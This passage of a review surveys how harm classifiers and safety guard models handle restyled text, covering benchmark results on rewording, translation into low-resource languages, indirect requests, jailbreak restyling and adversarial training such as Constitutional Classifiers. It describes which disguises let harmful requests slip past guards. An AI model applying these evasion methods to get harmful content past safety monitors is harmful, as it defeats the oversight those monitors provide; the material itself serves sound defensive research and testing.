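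Noise inflates the worst case far more than the average. If each of five placebo edits independently flipped 12.7% of verdicts, 49% of texts would flip at least once without any restyling. The real share would be lower, because chance flips tend to affect the same borderline texts. To adjust a worst-case flip rate over five rewrites, the tester therefore needs to make five placebo versions of each text and subtract the worst-case flip rate over those.

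Subtraction also assumes that the classifier is equally noisy on original and restyled text, which may be false. *Style Over Substance* (2026) left chatbot replies intact and added wrappers around them, such as a token refusal before a harmful answer, then scored each input three times with GPT-4o-mini as a safety judge. The judge's verdicts varied across the three runs for 0.5% of the original replies but 10% of those with a token refusal. Most of the effect was still systematic, since the token refusal flipped 19.9% of verdicts in a single run, 18.2% by majority vote of three runs, and 14.4% in all three. Scoring each rewrite several times separates noise from style more directly than a placebo does, but takes several times the compute.

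### Signs of a flawed test

A flip rate near zero can come from a classifier that flags nothing. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest general model that Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared, changed only 0.4% of its verdicts under the placebo and at most 3% under any rewrite. But it caught just 12.8% of the unsafe actions, so they excluded it from their conclusions. Training guards to be consistent can produce the same result. One method that Pinneri and Louizos tried gave very low flip rates, partly by pushing every score towards "safe", and made the guards less accurate.

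The test also needs harmless texts, to detect classifiers that flag a style regardless of content. A classifier that flags everything in verse will catch every harmful poem, but it will also flag every harmless one. The harmless texts have to go through the same rewriters as the harmful ones, since plain harmless texts would not reveal this problem. A few texts edited to remove the harm are also useful, because a classifier that responds to content should change its output on them.

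Results from a single rewriter are especially doubtful when the rewriter and the classifier are the same model. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote most of the rewrites in LinguaGuardBench and was also one of the guards tested. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that this overlap may have made Gemini look more stable than it is, though they had other evidence that the overlap did not explain its result.

Counting rewrites as independent trials can also overstate how much evidence a test provides. A text that is hard to classify in one form is often hard in the others, so five rewrites each of 100 texts provide less evidence than 500 unrelated texts. LinguaGuardBench has 1,220 labelled actions from only 58 user requests, and reports that its margins of error are probably too narrow for this reason. The number of original texts is a better guide to how much a result can support, and adding originals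 usually improves a test more than adding more rewrites of the same ones.

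## How harm classifiers have fared on restyled text

The results on authorship give reason to expect that a harm classifier can score well on ordinary text and still fail when the text's surface changes. They also suggest that those scores are a poor guide to which classifiers will fail. Researchers were testing similar ideas on hate-speech detectors five years before Llama Guard appeared.

### Hate-speech detectors

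In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven detectors from four earlier papers. Four of the designs, trained on the same Wikipedia comments, had nearly equal F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.87. But a detector trained on one dataset scored at most 0.51 on any other. Four of the five detectors tested on offensive but non-hateful tweets wrongly flagged at least 60% of them as hateful. The fifth let 89% through, but only because more than 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it treated unknown words as harmless.

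The researchers then used software to change the spelling or spacing of hateful texts, or to add unrelated harmless words, while keeping the texts readable to a person. Five of the detectors worked on whole words, and two worked on short sequences of characters. A word-based detector replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, so changing the spelling or spacing can erase the words it relies on. The most damaging spacing change cut the F1 score on hateful texts to 0.01 or less for all five word-based detectors. The scores of the two character-based detectors fell from 0.75 to about 0.55, because many short sequences survive such changes.

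That comparison is not quite fair, since the character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and the word-based ones on tweets. The difference is still believable because the mechanism is clear, but the scores on ordinary text did not predict it. One word-based detector scored 0.76 on ordinary text, slightly above both character-based ones, and fell to zero on the altered text.

Adding harmless words made both kinds of detector perform worse. Gröndahl and colleagues attributed this to classifiers scoring the text as a whole, which lets enough friendly material outweigh a hateful sentence, even though one such sentence makes the text hateful.

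### Style transfer

Unlike those changes, the attack by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Mind the Style of Text!* altered style in the sense of tone or register. They used software that rewrites a sentence in one of five styles, including those of tweets and song lyrics. They queried the classifier up to 50 times per text and counted a success if any version changed a correct verdict. They tested three classifiers on each task, all built on BERT, an early language model, or on smaller relatives of it.

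| Task | Accuracy on ordinary text | Texts with a successful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 88.1–91.7% | 91.5–96.2% |
| News, by topic | 91.0–91.3% | 58.4–89.5% |
| Hate speech | 90.6–92.5% | 31.0–59.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary text was about the same for all three tasks, but the hate-speech classifiers were much harder to mislead. Qi and colleagues suggest that abusive words largely determine those classifiers' outputs and are hard to remove by paraphrasing. If they are right, a harm classifier has an advantage over a stylometric one, because a faithful rewrite has to keep some of the evidence.

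The success rates are also overstated. People who read 200 of the successful film-review rewrites judged that only 49.5% still expressed the original opinion. Applying that percentage to the first row would reduce its success rate to between 45% and 48%. Nobody checked the hate-speech rewrites in this way.

In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues tested whether a classifier would learn style as a cue. They rewrote some of the training texts in one style and labelled them all "clean". The resulting classifiers labelled 90% to 94% of hateful texts in that style "clean", while their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 2.2 to 3.4 points. Real training data would rarely link a style to a label so strongly, but a standard test could easily miss a weaker link too.

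Guard models have since replaced these detectors in much of this research. They split an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces instead of discarding it, so misspellings do less damage. The better experiments now also check that rewriting preserves meaning, and they account for noise. With these controls, the effect of rewording has sometimes almost disappeared.

### Rewording and translating a request to an agent

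Demirkiran and Ernstberger built LinguaGuardBench from records of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and online banking. Before each action, a guard decides whether to block it based on the user's request, the task history and the proposed action. Of the benchmark's 1,220 actions, 868 are labelled safe and 352 unsafe. The researchers changed only the user's request and kept each action's label, so any change in the verdict had to come from the request or from noise.

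The researchers reworded each request in English in six ways: with typing errors, with different vocabulary, tersely, politely and at length, casually, and in a person's own paraphrase. They also translated it into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Every version had to keep the names, dates and amounts, and none could add urgency or permission. The 19 guards ranged from small open models to large commercial ones, and four were built specifically to judge agents. Partner-hosted guards, including Claude Sonnet 5, did not receive the Swahili and Amharic versions.

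The table gives results for nine guards. The two middle columns show the average percentage of verdicts that changed, minus the percentage that changed under the placebo edit. The last column still includes that noise.

| Guard | English rewording | Translation | Most verdicts changed by one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.8% (Turkish) |
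| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8% (Amharic) |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 0.5 | 2.2 | 8.3% (Amharic) |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.9% (Amharic) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 1.4 | 3.9 | 11.1% (Amharic) |
| TS-Guard 7.6B, built for agents | 1.4 | 3.4 | 9.3% (Turkish) |
| AgentDoG 4B, built for agents | 1.8 | 4.3 | 9.3% (Swahili and Amharic) |
| ShieldAgent 7B, built for agents | 3.5 | 7.7 | 12.1% (Swahili) |

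On average, the six English rewordings changed any general guard's verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did, though some individual rewordings had somewhat larger effects. Polite, long-winded requests changed 6.1% of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's verdicts, compared with 3.8% for the placebo. The same style lowered that guard's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raised Qwen 3.5 9B's by 3.0, so register still affected some small guards. Typing errors, which had badly degraded classifiers in 2018, shifted no guard's results by more than 1.1 points.

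Translation had a larger effect, which grew as the language became rarer. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average change beyond the placebo rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. The changes were also unevenly spread. When one request for a hotel recommendation in Paris was in Turkish instead of English, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the 26 actions that followed, up from 12%.

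The number of verdicts a guard changed is a poor measure of the harm done. ShieldAgent changed the most, but it blocked fewer safe actions in every other language than in English, where it blocked 44%, and the share of unsafe actions it caught did not fall significantly. Nemotron Nano 9B changed only 3.9% of its verdicts on Amharic, but mostly in the dangerous direction, and the share of unsafe actions it caught fell by 7.4 points from an already poor 54%. Under translation, the only guards with a statistically significant drop in that share had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended instead to block more safe actions, by up to 5.0 points. The frontier guards, the strongest commercial and open models in the test, shifted by about one point at most.

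These results partly support the prediction from authorship research. Several guards changed their verdicts when nothing relevant to safety had changed, which a test in English would not have revealed. But the two most accurate guards in English, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, were also among the most consistent, and the ranking of guards by accuracy hardly changed in any condition, so choosing the guard that was best on ordinary English requests would still have been a good choice.

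The experiment also gave the guards an easier task than an input filter has. The rewording was benign, with no attempt to make an unsafe request look safe, and the guards could still inspect the proposed action, which contained the evidence of harm unchanged. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's request from Gemini, its verdicts matched those it gave with the request in all 3,660 comparisons. Gemini therefore did not need the request on this benchmark, so its perfect stability does not show how well it would judge a restyled request without seeing the action.

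Some of the translation effect may not carry over to input filters either. In about 60% of cases, the history restated the request in English. Claude, TS-Guard and several small guards changed their verdicts more often in those cases, possibly because the request and its restatement were in different languages. Other guards changed theirs more often when there was no restatement, perhaps because they treated a foreign-language request as suspicious in itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and they had predicted only the second pattern.

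### One harmful request in five forms

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 370 harmful requests from two public collections, covering physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violence. Each request had five forms: the original English, an English paraphrase made by translating there and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They prepared every version in advance and sent identical text to five chatbot models. Another company's model then judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful aim. It agreed closely with a person who labelled 185 of the answers without seeing its verdicts.

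No single form drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Of the 20 comparisons between a rewritten form and the original, six showed a statistically significant difference, and five of those were reductions in unsafe answers. The one increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, from 7.6% to 13.5%. Unsafe rates are higher when an unsafe answer to any of the five forms counts.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original form | Worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form |
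|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest gap between the last two columns. It gave unsafe answers less often to every rewritten form than to the original, yet for 13% of the 370 requests it answered the original safely and at least one rewritten form unsafely. The average for each form would, on its own, suggest that rewording made this model safer.

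Noise does not seem to explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues sent the requests in their original form to two of the models five times, and although the wording of the answers varied, no request that got a safe answer the first time got an unsafe one later. Changes of meaning also explained little of the gap. The judge rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures as keeping the intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Leaving out the versions that failed this check lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

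The failures overlapped, as some requests drew unsafe answers in several forms. Depending on the model, between 12% and 28% of requests had at least one unsafe answer, compared with the 26% to 58% expected if each form had failed on an independent set of requests. Shared tools may have added to the overlap, because three of the four kinds of rewrite used the same translation software.

Rewriting also made the models refuse some harmless requests. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones were answered in their original form but refused in at least one other form. The rates for harmful and harmless requests are not strictly comparable because the two collections cover different subjects, but they suggest general instability more than a weakness confined to harmful requests. All five models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

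Deliberate restyling has produced much larger changes. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) report that it raised the share of unsafe answers across 31 models from 3.84% to about 55%.

Both studies measured whole models, not input filters. An unsafe answer means the model's training did not make it refuse and any filter in front of it did not block the request. A separate filter might have blocked some requests that the model answered, or missed others that the model refused, so neither study gives a filter's miss rate.

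### What filters miss when a request is less explicit

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested the filters and the model separately on 647 harmful requests. Each request had a blunt version that stated its aim outright, a direct version that stated it plainly, and an indirect version that implied it. Two language models and two people checked that the intent stayed the same across versions. Karne set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless messages and used that threshold for all three versions.

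| Guard | Indirect requests flagged | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 59% | 74% | 76% |

This is the clearest recent support for the prediction from authorship research. The guard that caught the fewest blunt requests caught the most indirect ones. A developer who compared Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard only on blunt requests would have chosen Llama Guard 3, which scored 18 points higher on those but missed 85% of the indirect versions.

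The chatbot's own refusals did not make up for the loss. Gemma 4 31B, the model Karne tested, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. Each guard also missed between 153 and 321 of those 344. Even when the thresholds were lowered until the guards flagged 10% of harmless messages, they still missed more than a third of the 344 on average.

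Karne also tested whether the guards were responding to bluntness itself. He calculated the average difference in Qwen3Guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt versions of a request, then added that difference to the guard's activity as it processed indirect requests, without changing their text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the chatbot had answered, up from 26%. A difference calculated only from harmless requests had nearly the same effect. Qwen3Guard had apparently learned something close to a rule that flags every blunt text, although it must also use other cues, since it rarely flags harmless messages.

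The three versions may not all deserve the same verdict. An indirect request gives a guard less evidence of bad intent, and an innocent person might well send it. Karne's best answer to this objection is that two automatic graders both found harmful material in the chatbot's answers to 297 of the 344 requests. But the graders compared the answers with the original requests, which the guards had not seen. The 10,000 harmless messages were ordinary conversation, so the 1% false positive rate may not hold for innocent people who ask about the same subjects indirectly. Some of the misses in the first column are therefore probably due to missing information, which better handling of style would not fix.

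### Rewording, language and deliberate restyling

Large recent guards seem only modestly sensitive to ordinary rewording, but the evidence is less reassuring for guards that judge the reworded text itself. Pinneri and Louizos reported average flip rates between 28% and 51% for six guards of up to 9 billion parameters, and between 7% and 25% after consistency training. Those are worst-case rates in which borderline texts weigh heavily, which partly explains the contrast with LinguaGuardBench. The style can also change the direction of the effect. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote chatbot answers as lists, news reports or stories. Several safety judges passed more unsafe answers when they were rewritten as stories, whereas Llama Guard flagged more safe ones. Lists made all the judges slightly more accurate.

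Sensitivity to language is larger, and it is easier to predict because it tends to be worst in languages with little training data. Accuracy also seems to fall more when the translated text is the one being judged. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 58.8% of unsafe requests in English and 49.6% in nine Southeast Asian languages. Training on many languages does not remove the problem. The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 that Lenin and colleagues released in November 2026 missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi, although its overall scores in Arabic and the European and East Asian languages were close to its score in English. Developers can find such gaps by testing each language their users write in.

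Sensitivity to deliberate restyling is harder to bound, because the rewriter can search for a style that works. It also differs sharply between guards. *Style Over Substance* also tested two deployed guards. Adding a false claim about the answer's purpose made Llama Guard 4 reverse 12.3% of its correct verdicts, and almost all of these reversals recurred in repeat tests. Additions that changed only the tone reversed 1.7%. No addition reversed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which was within its noise. Yet in Karne's tests the larger gpt-oss-safeguard-120B missed 41% of the indirect requests, so a developer cannot infer from one kind of restyling how a guard will handle another.

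## Training on rewritten text

A developer who finds that a guard misses indirect or translated requests can add such requests to its training data. In adversarial training, the developer adds rewritten texts with the labels of the originals, so that the algorithm minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_j \ell(f_\theta(x_{ij}), y_i)\Big]$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th rewrite of text $x_i$. The rewrites make stylistic shortcuts less profitable. In the made-up collection of 2,000 blunt and polite texts, flagging bluntness gave the right verdict 90% of the time and reading the content 85%. If the developer adds polite versions of the 900 blunt harmful texts, the bluntness rule is right only 62% of the time, and training should favour content.

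This is the best-supported defence in the authorship literature, but the same experiments also show its limits.

### Fifteen bloggers and two obfuscators

Zhai and colleagues used the random forest that had identified the right blogger out of 15 in 76.7% of cases. They ran the posts through two obfuscators, Mutant-X and DS-PAN. Mutant-X tunes its word substitutions to a classifier. DS-PAN, one of the best performers in the PAN competition, uses fixed rules and no classifier. It swaps words, expands or creates contractions such as "I'm", and deletes linking phrases and anything in parentheses.

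The researchers then retrained the classifier on different mixtures of posts, keeping the total at 1,200. The table shows how often each version identified the right author.

| Training posts | Tested on originals | Tested on DS-PAN | Tested on Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| DS-PAN | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| DS-PAN and Mutant-X | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
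| DS-PAN, Mutant-X and originals | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Obfuscation lowered the ordinary classifier's score by 26 and 32 percentage points. Training on text from the obfuscator the writer used recovered most of that loss, with 68.6% on DS-PAN and 75.7% on Mutant-X. Training on text from both obfuscators recovered somewhat less, but doesn't require knowing which one the writer used.

Training on the wrong obfuscator gave mixed results. The classifier trained only on Mutant-X did slightly worse on DS-PAN posts than the one with no adversarial training, 48.5% against 50.7%. Zhai and colleagues describe mismatched training as no worse than none, which is true on average across the two mismatches (52.9% against 47.5%) but not in this case. The gap is only about seven of the 300 test posts, so training on Mutant-X probably made no difference here.

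In the other direction, training on DS-PAN raised accuracy on Mutant-X posts by 13 points, and training on Mutant-X itself added another 18. Zhai and colleagues attribute the 13 points to training on altered text of any kind and the 18 to training on the same obfuscator used in the test. DS-PAN makes more and larger changes than Mutant-X, so training on heavily rewritten text may prepare a classifier for lightly rewritten text, but not the reverse.

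The 13 points may have another explanation. Gröndahl and Asokan found that Mutant-X's rewrites often fail against a forest retrained on the same texts, so almost any retrained forest might do better on these posts, whatever its training data. The DS-PAN results are more trustworthy in this respect. A rewriter could also run Mutant-X again against the retrained classifier, which would be a harder test.

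Training on original and rewritten posts together cut accuracy on original posts from 76.7% to 66.3%. Some of this loss probably comes from the experiment's design, which fixed the training set at 1,200 posts with equal shares of each kind, so only about 400 were originals. A developer who adds rewrites without removing originals would probably lose less accuracy.

The benefit also varied widely between authors. On DS-PAN posts, accuracy for one blogger rose from 45% to 80%, while for another it never exceeded 35%.

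### Restyled computer programs

*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applied adversarial training to classifiers that identify who wrote a computer program. Code suits such experiments because software can restyle it without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables, turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or splitting a function in two.

They used two automatic rewriters. One searches for up to three changes that mislead the classifier, querying it during the search, and takes about 40 minutes per program. The other imitates the coding habits of a different programmer in the collection without querying the classifier, and takes 1.5 seconds. For C++ programs by 204 people, the table shows the share of programs that a classifier attributed correctly before rewriting but incorrectly afterwards.

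| Rewrites added in training | Misled by the guided search | Misled by style copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 94.8% |
| Guided search | 61.4% | 100.0% |
| Style copying | 80.6% | 15.8% |
| Both | 63.5% | 15.8% |
| RoPGen | 58.3% | 15.0% |

Training on the guided search's output did not protect the classifier against programs restyled by copying, all of which misled it after this training. Training on copied styles nearly solved that problem but gave only seven points of protection against the guided search.

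RoPGen, the researchers' full method, also changes individual features of each program and trains parts of the network separately on the results. For the C++ programs, it improved little on training with both kinds of rewrite, but on a collection of C programs it lowered the success rate of style copying from 27.9% to 12.4%. The low figures for style copying are a best case, because the same technique produced the training and test rewrites.

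RoPGen's effect on accuracy for unaltered programs depended on the classifier. The one in the table improved from 88.2% to 92.1%, while a second dropped from 84.8% to 67.6%. Style copying still misled the second classifier 35% of the time. RoPGen also raised its training time from about a minute to 98 minutes, but barely changed the time it needed to classify a program.

Both experiments suggest that adversarial training should help harm classifiers most against rewriters seen in training. The benefit against other rewriters should be smaller and harder to predict, and the training may reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

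### Training guards to score paraphrases alike

Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models to give paraphrases of the same text the same score. The models scored chatbot replies, not users' requests, so the results apply more to checking replies than to filtering requests.

The method needs no safety labels. The guard gives each of a reply's $n$ machine-written paraphrases a score $p_i$ between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). A formula turns these scores into one target $\hat{p}$, and training minimises the average distance from it:

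$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The simplest training target is the mean score across paraphrases, but it can teach the wrong verdict. Suppose a guard scores five paraphrases of a reply for safety at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.99. It classifies the first three as unsafe, but the mean is 0.51, so training pulls all five towards "safe".

In the experiment, training on means made the guards very consistent, partly by pushing their scores upwards. Some guards stopped giving any reply a confidently unsafe score, and average accuracy fell slightly. Extreme scores can't fully explain these problems, because training on medians, which largely ignore them, caused similar ones. The loss itself is also flawed, because it is zero for any guard that gives every text the same score. If a guard already scores most replies as safe, the easiest way to reach zero is to score everything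 as safe.

Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose the target based on the skew of the scores. They converted the scores to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and checked whether one tail was longer. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 in the example above. If a few scored much less safe, it was the 75th percentile. If the scores were roughly symmetrical, it was the 40th.

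The next table shows results before and after this training. The flip rates are worst cases over each reply's paraphrases. The first column weights the confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe bands equally, and the next two split the same replies by the guard's verdict on the original. Accuracy is measured on a separate set of human-labelled replies.

| Guard | Flipped, average of bands | Flipped, first classified unsafe | Flipped, first classified safe | Accuracy |
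|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
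| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The band average makes the training look more effective than it was. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by a constant. This moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it can't change a verdict. Even so, it cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard's average from 44.5% to 20.3%, a bigger improvement than the training achieved, just by moving replies from one band to another. (The 24.7% is also doubtful on its own terms, since the three band rates reported for that guard after training average 27.8%.)

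Splitting the replies by their original verdict avoids this problem. Among replies first classified as unsafe, where a flip would let a harmful answer through, flips became less common for all six guards, though the larger Llama Guard improved by only nine points. Among replies first classified as safe, flips became more common for five of the six. Training changed some verdicts on the original replies, so the groups before and after training do not contain exactly the same replies.

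Pinneri and Louizos report percentages without the number of replies behind them, so the group sizes can only be partly inferred. One guard had a flip rate of 0.06% among confidently safe replies, which requires more than 1,500 of them. The rates for confidently unsafe replies include 22.22% and 5.26%, which match 2 out of 9 and 1 out of 19, though larger groups could give the same figures. If the unsafe groups were that small, their rates are very uncertain, and the small rise in the flip rate among the much more numerous safe replies could have added more flips than the training removed elsewhere.

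Accuracy rose by one to three points for five guards and barely changed for the sixth, so the training did not simply teach them to call everything safe. However, ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below 50% on a two-way decision, so its consistency is of little use.

Pinneri and Louizos then tested the guards on styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. Of the 18 flip rates (three bands for each of six guards), 14 fell after training and four rose. Granite Guardian 8B's rate for confidently safe replies rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Averaged over all guards and bands, the flip rate fell from 50% to 37% on these styles and from 36% to 15% on ordinary paraphrases, so the proportional improvement was less than half as large on unseen styles. Band averages are a poor measure of the absolute effect, but these two can be compared because they were calculated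 the same way.

This supports the prediction from authorship research. The advantage of familiar rewrites may be larger than measured, because the same small language model wrote all the automatic paraphrases and only the instructions were new. Pinneri and Louizos call for tests on paraphrases written by people.

Another risk is training on paraphrases that change the meaning, which teaches the guard to ignore differences that should affect its scores. Training brought the larger Llama Guard's scores for "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" closer together, at 0.12 and 0.44, but this is an improvement only if the two sentences mean the same thing.

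### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses rewriting on a larger scale and with labels. It starts from a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content, called a "constitution". A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every item on the list. Software then produces more versions by translating and paraphrasing them, wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. The developers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, adding ordinary harmless text.

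This approach allows an unusually direct check of whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. For their test set, Sharma and colleagues gave each rewritten request to a model without safeguards, compared its answer with the answer to the original request, and dropped the rewrite if the two answers had too little in common. The check suits harm classifiers well because a request too garbled to get a useful answer hardly needs blocking.

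The main automatic test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, built from techniques and transformations absent from the training data. The chatbot with both classifiers blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. When the researchers held the false positive rate fixed, classifiers trained on more transformations generally caught more attempts.

The 95% figure for unseen techniques is consistent with the prediction because it covers a whole system, including a classifier that reads the chatbot's answers, and an unfamiliar request can still produce a familiar kind of answer. The answer classifiers did better on the unseen techniques than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suspect that heavily disguised requests made the chatbot's answers worse and more suspicious-looking. The request classifiers did worse on unseen techniques, as expected,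 and the gap was smaller for larger models. In earlier experiments, the researchers had also tried training the model behind a chatbot on successful attacks, but the benefit did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to code.

About 183 active participants had tested an earlier prototype, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions for bounties of up to $15,000. Nobody found a technique that worked on all ten. The most successful reports used two main tactics. One was to reword a harmful question so that it seemed innocent, much like the indirect requests in Karne's tests. The other was to ask for very long answers, which earned points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers.

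The prototype was robust partly because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. A developer who looked only at average traffic would have missed that its false alarms were concentrated in chemistry. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions in a standard chemistry test but 26% of those in a graduate-level one.

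Harmless examples also helped the classifiers catch harmful text. Adding synthetic harmless requests and answers to the pool of ordinary text improved robustness by more than 40%. The researchers set the thresholds to limit false alarms, so a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold and catch more harmful chemistry.

In further testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses that more rewriting might not have fixed. People could scatter a request through a longer text or have the chatbot disguise its answer. The researchers responded by giving the classifier the request and the answer together. The rate of serious successful attacks fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, although these rates rest on only 13 and two successes, respectively.

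A version that uses less compute, combining a probe with a separate classifier, refused 0.05% of real traffic in December 2025. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design.

### A training procedure

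The experiments suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to train a harm classifier on restyled text.

1. Choose several rewriters that work in different ways, such as translation, a language model writing in several registers, people, and a search guided by the classifier. For recent guards, translation deserves more of the budget than English paraphrase, because it shifted verdicts more in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests. People are worth paying too. Waibl and colleagues found that 20 of 24 systems caught machine-generated and paraphrased harmful requests slightly more often than the other harmful requests in their collection, so machine rewrites alone may be too easy.

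2. Check the rewrites before training on them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, keeps only paraphrases with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85 to the original. In early trials, a lower limit let in changes of meaning and a higher one removed useful variety. The right limit will differ for other data, and a person still has to read a sample.

3. Put harmless texts through the same rewriters. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a method that rewrites each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles but leaves the harmless document around it unchanged. A classifier trained this way could learn that machine-written sentences are malicious.

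4. Add the rewrites to the original texts instead of replacing them, so that the classifier still sees as much ordinary text as before.

5. Train a second copy for the same number of steps without any rewrites. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) shows why, in an experiment on models that control robots. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered a model's success rate by 38 points. After extra training without paraphrases, the loss was 32 points, and after training with them it disappeared. Without the second copy, the researchers would have credited the paraphrases with six points that came from extra training alone. Adding a term to the loss that explicitly rewarded consistency brought no measurable further gain, so a developer who has labels may not need one.

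6. Measure accuracy on ordinary text at the threshold the classifier will have in use, and measure false positives separately for specialist subjects close to the harmful ones.

7. Leave one rewriter out of training and test on it. Then repeat the whole process, leaving out a different rewriter each time. The results on the omitted rewriters estimate how the classifier will do on a style it has never met, and the results on the others do not. The developer can then train the final version on all of them.

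## Flagging restyled text or undoing the restyling

Adversarial training changes the classifier. A developer can also flag texts that seem to have been restyled, or rewrite incoming texts again into a style the classifier handles well. Authorship researchers have tried both of these defences.

### Recognising disguise by people

Afroz and colleagues asked whether a program could detect that writers were hiding their style, even if it could not identify them. They used texts by 68 people who had done the same tasks as Brennan and colleagues' participants: supplying ordinary essays and reports, describing their neighbourhood in a disguised style, and imitating Cormac McCarthy. The researchers trained classifiers to sort the texts into these three types, using three sets of features. The table gives F1 scores.

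| Features | Ordinary | Disguised | Imitation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 707 Writeprints features | 0.980 | 0.895 | 0.850 | 0.966 |
| 20 features from research on lying | 0.957 | 0.599 | 0.753 | 0.920 |
| Nine simple measurements | 0.945 | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.890 |

Most of the texts were ordinary, so the overall scores make the detection of disguise look better than it was. The nine measurements scored 0.89 overall but did badly on both disguised texts and imitations. The Writeprints classifier did much better, correctly labelling 86.1% of the disguised texts and 82.9% of the imitations while mislabelling only 1.5% of the ordinary texts.

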